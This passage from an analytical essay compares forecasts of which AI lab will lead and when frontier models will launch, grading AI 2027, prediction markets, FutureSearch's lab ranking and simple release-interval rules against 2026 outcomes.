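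The single-leader view also predicts that labs will hold models back for longer as AI research speeds up. The few known delays don't show this so far, since the longest was four months, for o3 in early 2025, and the shortest was four weeks, for Astra. The view will have much stronger support if labs begin to hold models back for six months or more while using them freely for research, and the safety problems they cite no longer explain the wait.

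## How well have forecasts of leaders and release dates done?

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated the gaps between labs. AI 2027 predicted that the leader's rivals would be further behind than they were, while some people expected followers to close gaps that are still open. A forecast that the gaps would stay about the same would have been more accurate.

### AI 2027's single leader

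AI 2027 put the other American companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain in late 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and estimated the real lead at zero to two months. The Epoch index gives a similar figure, and the race was still close in late October 2026. The scenario was more accurate about China, since the best Chinese models were about six months behind in 2026, as DeepCent was at the start of the scenario.

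A reader of the AI Futures Project blog objected that the grading left out which company was in the lead. The reader doubted that any company led overall, since each was ahead in a different area.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also found that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as predicted. For example, AI 2027 expected a score of 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model got 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion a year compared with a predicted $18 billion.

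If progress continues at 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted, the takeoff it placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the takeoff would fall between mid-2028 and mid-2030. OpenBrain, the scenario's leading lab, gains most of its advantage during the takeoff, so the close race of 2026 is stronger evidence against the scenario's starting point than against its claim that automated research will make leads grow.

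### Forecasts that followers would fade or catch up

The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted that AGI would arrive by 2027 and that open-source models would fade. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) calls the open-source forecast the essay's clearest miss. Open-weight models have instead stayed several months behind the frontier.

Others expected open-weight models to catch up with closed ones. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026), by a founder of the AI company Doubleword, measured how much earlier a closed model had reached the same Artificial Analysis index score as the best open-weight model at each date. That lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through it reached zero around December 3, 2026.

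The prediction didn't come true. In late November, the top two models on the index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were both closed, and open-weight models were still months behind in early December.

Dborin doubted the date from the beginning. Repeating the exercise on 18 benchmarks gave an average lag of just under five months, with almost no trend. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most of the other tests it had grown moderately. The nearly flat average was the better forecast, since Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 range from four to six months.

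The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted in 2025 that a Chinese lab would overtake American labs on a major leaderboard, such as LMArena or Artificial Analysis. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counts this prediction as correct because Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached first place in July on Arena's WebDev board, which covers a single type of task.

That grade is generous. Before the grading, the State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* said that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar" and that the result should cover broad capability. By that standard, the forecast was at best partly right, because Kimi K3 was still about four months behind on the Epoch index.

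The State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 forecasts it has graded since 2018. Its authors grade their own forecasts and conclude that they get the timing wrong more often than the direction. In 2018, for instance, they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become part of the US-China trade war. They graded this a miss a year later, but by 2022 chips were at the center of US export controls.

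### FutureSearch's pick for the end of 2026

Early in 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch predicted that Anthropic would be the top lab at the end of the year. Its *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* ranked five labs on five factors.

| Lab | Models | Data | Computing power | Talent | Research automation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
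| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |

Google has the best average, but FutureSearch gave more weight to talent and research automation. Anthropic comes out ahead only if each of those two factors counts more than 1.75 times as much as each of the other factors. FutureSearch's reason for this weighting was close to the single-leader view. It expected the lab with the best feedback loop in AI research to win, and it thought Claude Code was already making Anthropic's researchers more productive.

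The forecast is hard to grade because it is about the quality of a lab's AI systems "broadly construed" and isn't tied to a particular ranking. By early December it looked right or nearly right. PYMNTS reported in November that Fable 5.2 had taken first place on the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, although OpenAI and Anthropic had recently been tied on Epoch AI's index. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra was the latest frontier model but that he was still mostly using Claude Opus 5.5.

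FutureSearch already thought Anthropic had the best models when it predicted that Anthropic would lead, so the forecast mostly required the ranking to stay the same. Its claim that a research feedback loop could be decisive was bolder. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that the loop exists, but Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is too narrow to be decisive.

### Prediction markets

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 66 cents implies a probability of about 66%. By mid-August 2026, traders on Kalshi had put more than $8.7 million into a market on which company would have the best AI on December 31, as decided by the LM Arena ranking. Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026) gives the odds as 66% for Anthropic's Claude, 14.5% for ChatGPT and 9.4% for Grok.

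In another Kalshi market, traders bet on whose model will lead the coding section of the benchmark LiveBench at the end of the year. According to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), traders gave Anthropic a nearly 60% chance in late August, when Fable 5 was about two points ahead of OpenAI's best model. A panel of eight experts gave Anthropic only 35% and OpenAI 36.7%. Seven of the eight thought a new OpenAI coding model was the most likely thing to change the order.

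A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The traders will score 0.16 and the panel 0.42 if Anthropic finishes first, or 0.36 and 0.12 if it doesn't. One result can't show which group is the better forecaster, because events correctly given a 60% chance should still not happen four times in ten.

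In mid-October, Polymarket traders gave Google a 70% chance of having the best model at month's end, Anthropic 23%, and OpenAI less than 1% (吳, 2026, *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*). But OpenAI was at or near the top of the Epoch index that month, so the traders were probably forecasting a ranking that favored different models. The odds in a "best model" market apply only to the leaderboard used to settle the contract.

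None of these three articles gives a score for the markets' past accuracy, and all three markets are about who will lead, not when a model will launch. Forecasts of how capable the best models will be have been scored. Epoch AI analyzed a survey in which 421 people made predictions for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They were further off on hacking tasks, predicting 62% when the result was 82%, and on the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, predicting $16 billion when it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had no questions about how the labs would rank or when they would release models.

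### Two simple rules for release dates

OpenAI's main releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 came 97, 29, 56, 28 and 49 days apart. The simplest forecast is that the next gap will equal the median, 49 days. GPT-5.5 launched on April 23, 2026, so this forecast puts the next main release on June 11.

The actual release date depends on whether a limited preview counts. OpenAI opened one on June 26, 15 days after the forecast date (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026), and made the model generally available on July 9, 28 days after the forecast date. Xinhua's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 AI model family* (2026) reported that the US government had asked for the delay because of cybersecurity concerns. Stan's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 was the first American frontier model the government cleared through an access review. Earlier release intervals therefore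 could not have predicted the wait.

A rival rule forecasts OpenAI's next launch by counting from the release of Anthropic's latest top model. OpenAI's five launches from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 came 44, 17, 0, 28 and 7 days after such a release, a median of 17. On April 23 the rule gave no date, because nobody outside Anthropic knew when its next top model would come out. The release of Claude Opus 4.8 put the forecast at June 14, and the release of Fable 5 moved it to June 26, the day the preview began.

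The match is weaker evidence than it looks that OpenAI was responding to Fable 5, although Techzine's *GPT-5.6 now widely available* did describe the model as OpenAI's response to Anthropic. Other reasonable versions of the rule give different dates. Counting from the latest launch by any rival gives June 23, and using the median time from each Anthropic launch to OpenAI's next one, which is seven days, gives June 16. All versions of the rule give dates about two or three weeks too early for the general release.

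The five gaps between Anthropic's top models from Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.8 were 55, 56, 73, 70 and 42 days. Adding the median gap of 56 days to Opus 4.8's release date gives a forecast of July 23 for the next launch. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on July 24, so the forecast was one day early if only the Opus line counts. But Fable 5 had come out on June 9, and if it counts, the forecast was 44 days late. Fable 5 was Anthropic's most capable public model when it launched. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (Willison, 2026) reports that Opus 5 had passed it on the Artificial Analysis index.

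The rival rule predicts Fable 5's release date much better. Anthropic's launches came a median of 42 days after OpenAI's most recent launch, which gives a forecast of June 4, five days before the actual release. However, six weeks is not a quick response, and Anthropic had already announced the similar Mythos Preview before GPT-5.5 came out.

The table applies both rules, with the same medians, to every top model the two labs released from June to November 2026. It uses general release dates, except for GPT-6 Astra, which launched first to a limited group. "Early" means the forecast date came before the launch.

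| Launch | Date | Interval rule | Error in days | Rival rule | Error in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July 9 | June 11 | 28 early | June 26 | 13 early |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sept. 3 | Aug. 27 | 7 early | Sept. 18 | 15 late |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Nov. 17 | Oct. 22 | 26 early | Nov. 26 | 9 late |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | July 23 | 44 late | June 4 | 5 early |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | Aug. 4 | 11 late | Aug. 20 | 27 late |
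| Claude Fable 5.1 | Sept. 1 | Sept. 18 | 17 late | Aug. 20 | 12 early |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Sept. 22 | Oct. 27 | 35 late | Oct. 15 | 23 late |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Nov. 9 | Nov. 17 | 8 late | Oct. 15 | 25 early |

The average error is 22 days for the interval rule and 16 for the rival rule. But the rival rule has an unfair advantage because its forecast is updated whenever the other lab launches. Its forecast for GPT-6 Astra was made on September 1, two days before the launch, while the interval rule's was made in July. An earlier rival-rule forecast, made after Opus 5 launched, was for August 10, but OpenAI launched no top model then. If only the first forecast after each OpenAI launch counts, the rival rule's average error for OpenAI rises from 12 days to 29, compared with 20 for the interval rule.

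The interval rule predicted every OpenAI release too early and every Anthropic release too late. Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 5* (2026) reported four Claude 5 releases in less than two months, a pace that the previous year's gaps between releases did not suggest. OpenAI slowed down, and safety or government concerns affected all three of its launches.

### How many launches would settle it

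The five gaps between OpenAI's releases ranged from 28 to 97 days. If a rival's launch typically moves a release by a week or two, that much ordinary variation will hide the effect.

A fairer test is to count how many OpenAI launches come on the same day as an Anthropic launch or within the next seven days. If Anthropic launches every seven weeks and OpenAI ignores its schedule, about one in six OpenAI launches would fall in that window by chance. Two of the five did. Chance alone would produce at least two about 20% of the time, but that result would also be unsurprising if OpenAI were deliberately following Anthropic half the time.

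If the true share of OpenAI's launches that fall in that window is half, a test would need about 12 launches to have an 80% chance of detecting the pattern while keeping the risk of a false alarm below 5%. At one launch every seven weeks, that is about 19 months. If the true share is only a third, the test would need 40 to 50 launches, or about six years, and both labs would surely change their habits in that time. Combining several labs would be quicker, but they may not all respond to rivals in the same way. Evidence of the date a lab had originally planned, as with GPT-5.2, is more informative than many launch dates.

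### What each model can forecast

The single-leader view is most useful for forecasting the order of the labs, since it implies that the leading lab will stay ahead. For most of the period from September 2024 to June 2026, a prediction that OpenAI would still be leading a month later was correct. This doesn't confirm the view's explanation that a lead helps a lab stay ahead, because the same forecast works whenever leads last for months, whatever the cause. The view's more distinctive forecast, that the gaps between labs will grow, has so far been wrong among the top three labs.

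The multi-lab view can't be used to predict which lab will lead, but it has been right about the size of the gaps between the top labs, which have mostly stayed at a few months or less. Forecasting when that will change would require knowing whether the leader's advantage is about to compound faster than other labs can catch up.

Formal models of release timing can explain a pattern of launches more easily than they can predict one. In Qi's example, the spacing depends on the first-mover advantage and on how fast quality improves, and nobody has measured either for a frontier lab. Past launches are a better guide to the average spacing, but the interval rule's error of 22 days is almost half the average gap it was used to predict.

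None of the race models can predict an exact release date. In the last days before a launch, the best forecast usually comes from the lab itself. OpenAI said in the first days of September that GPT-6 Astra would be released soon, Axios reported, and the model came out that same week.
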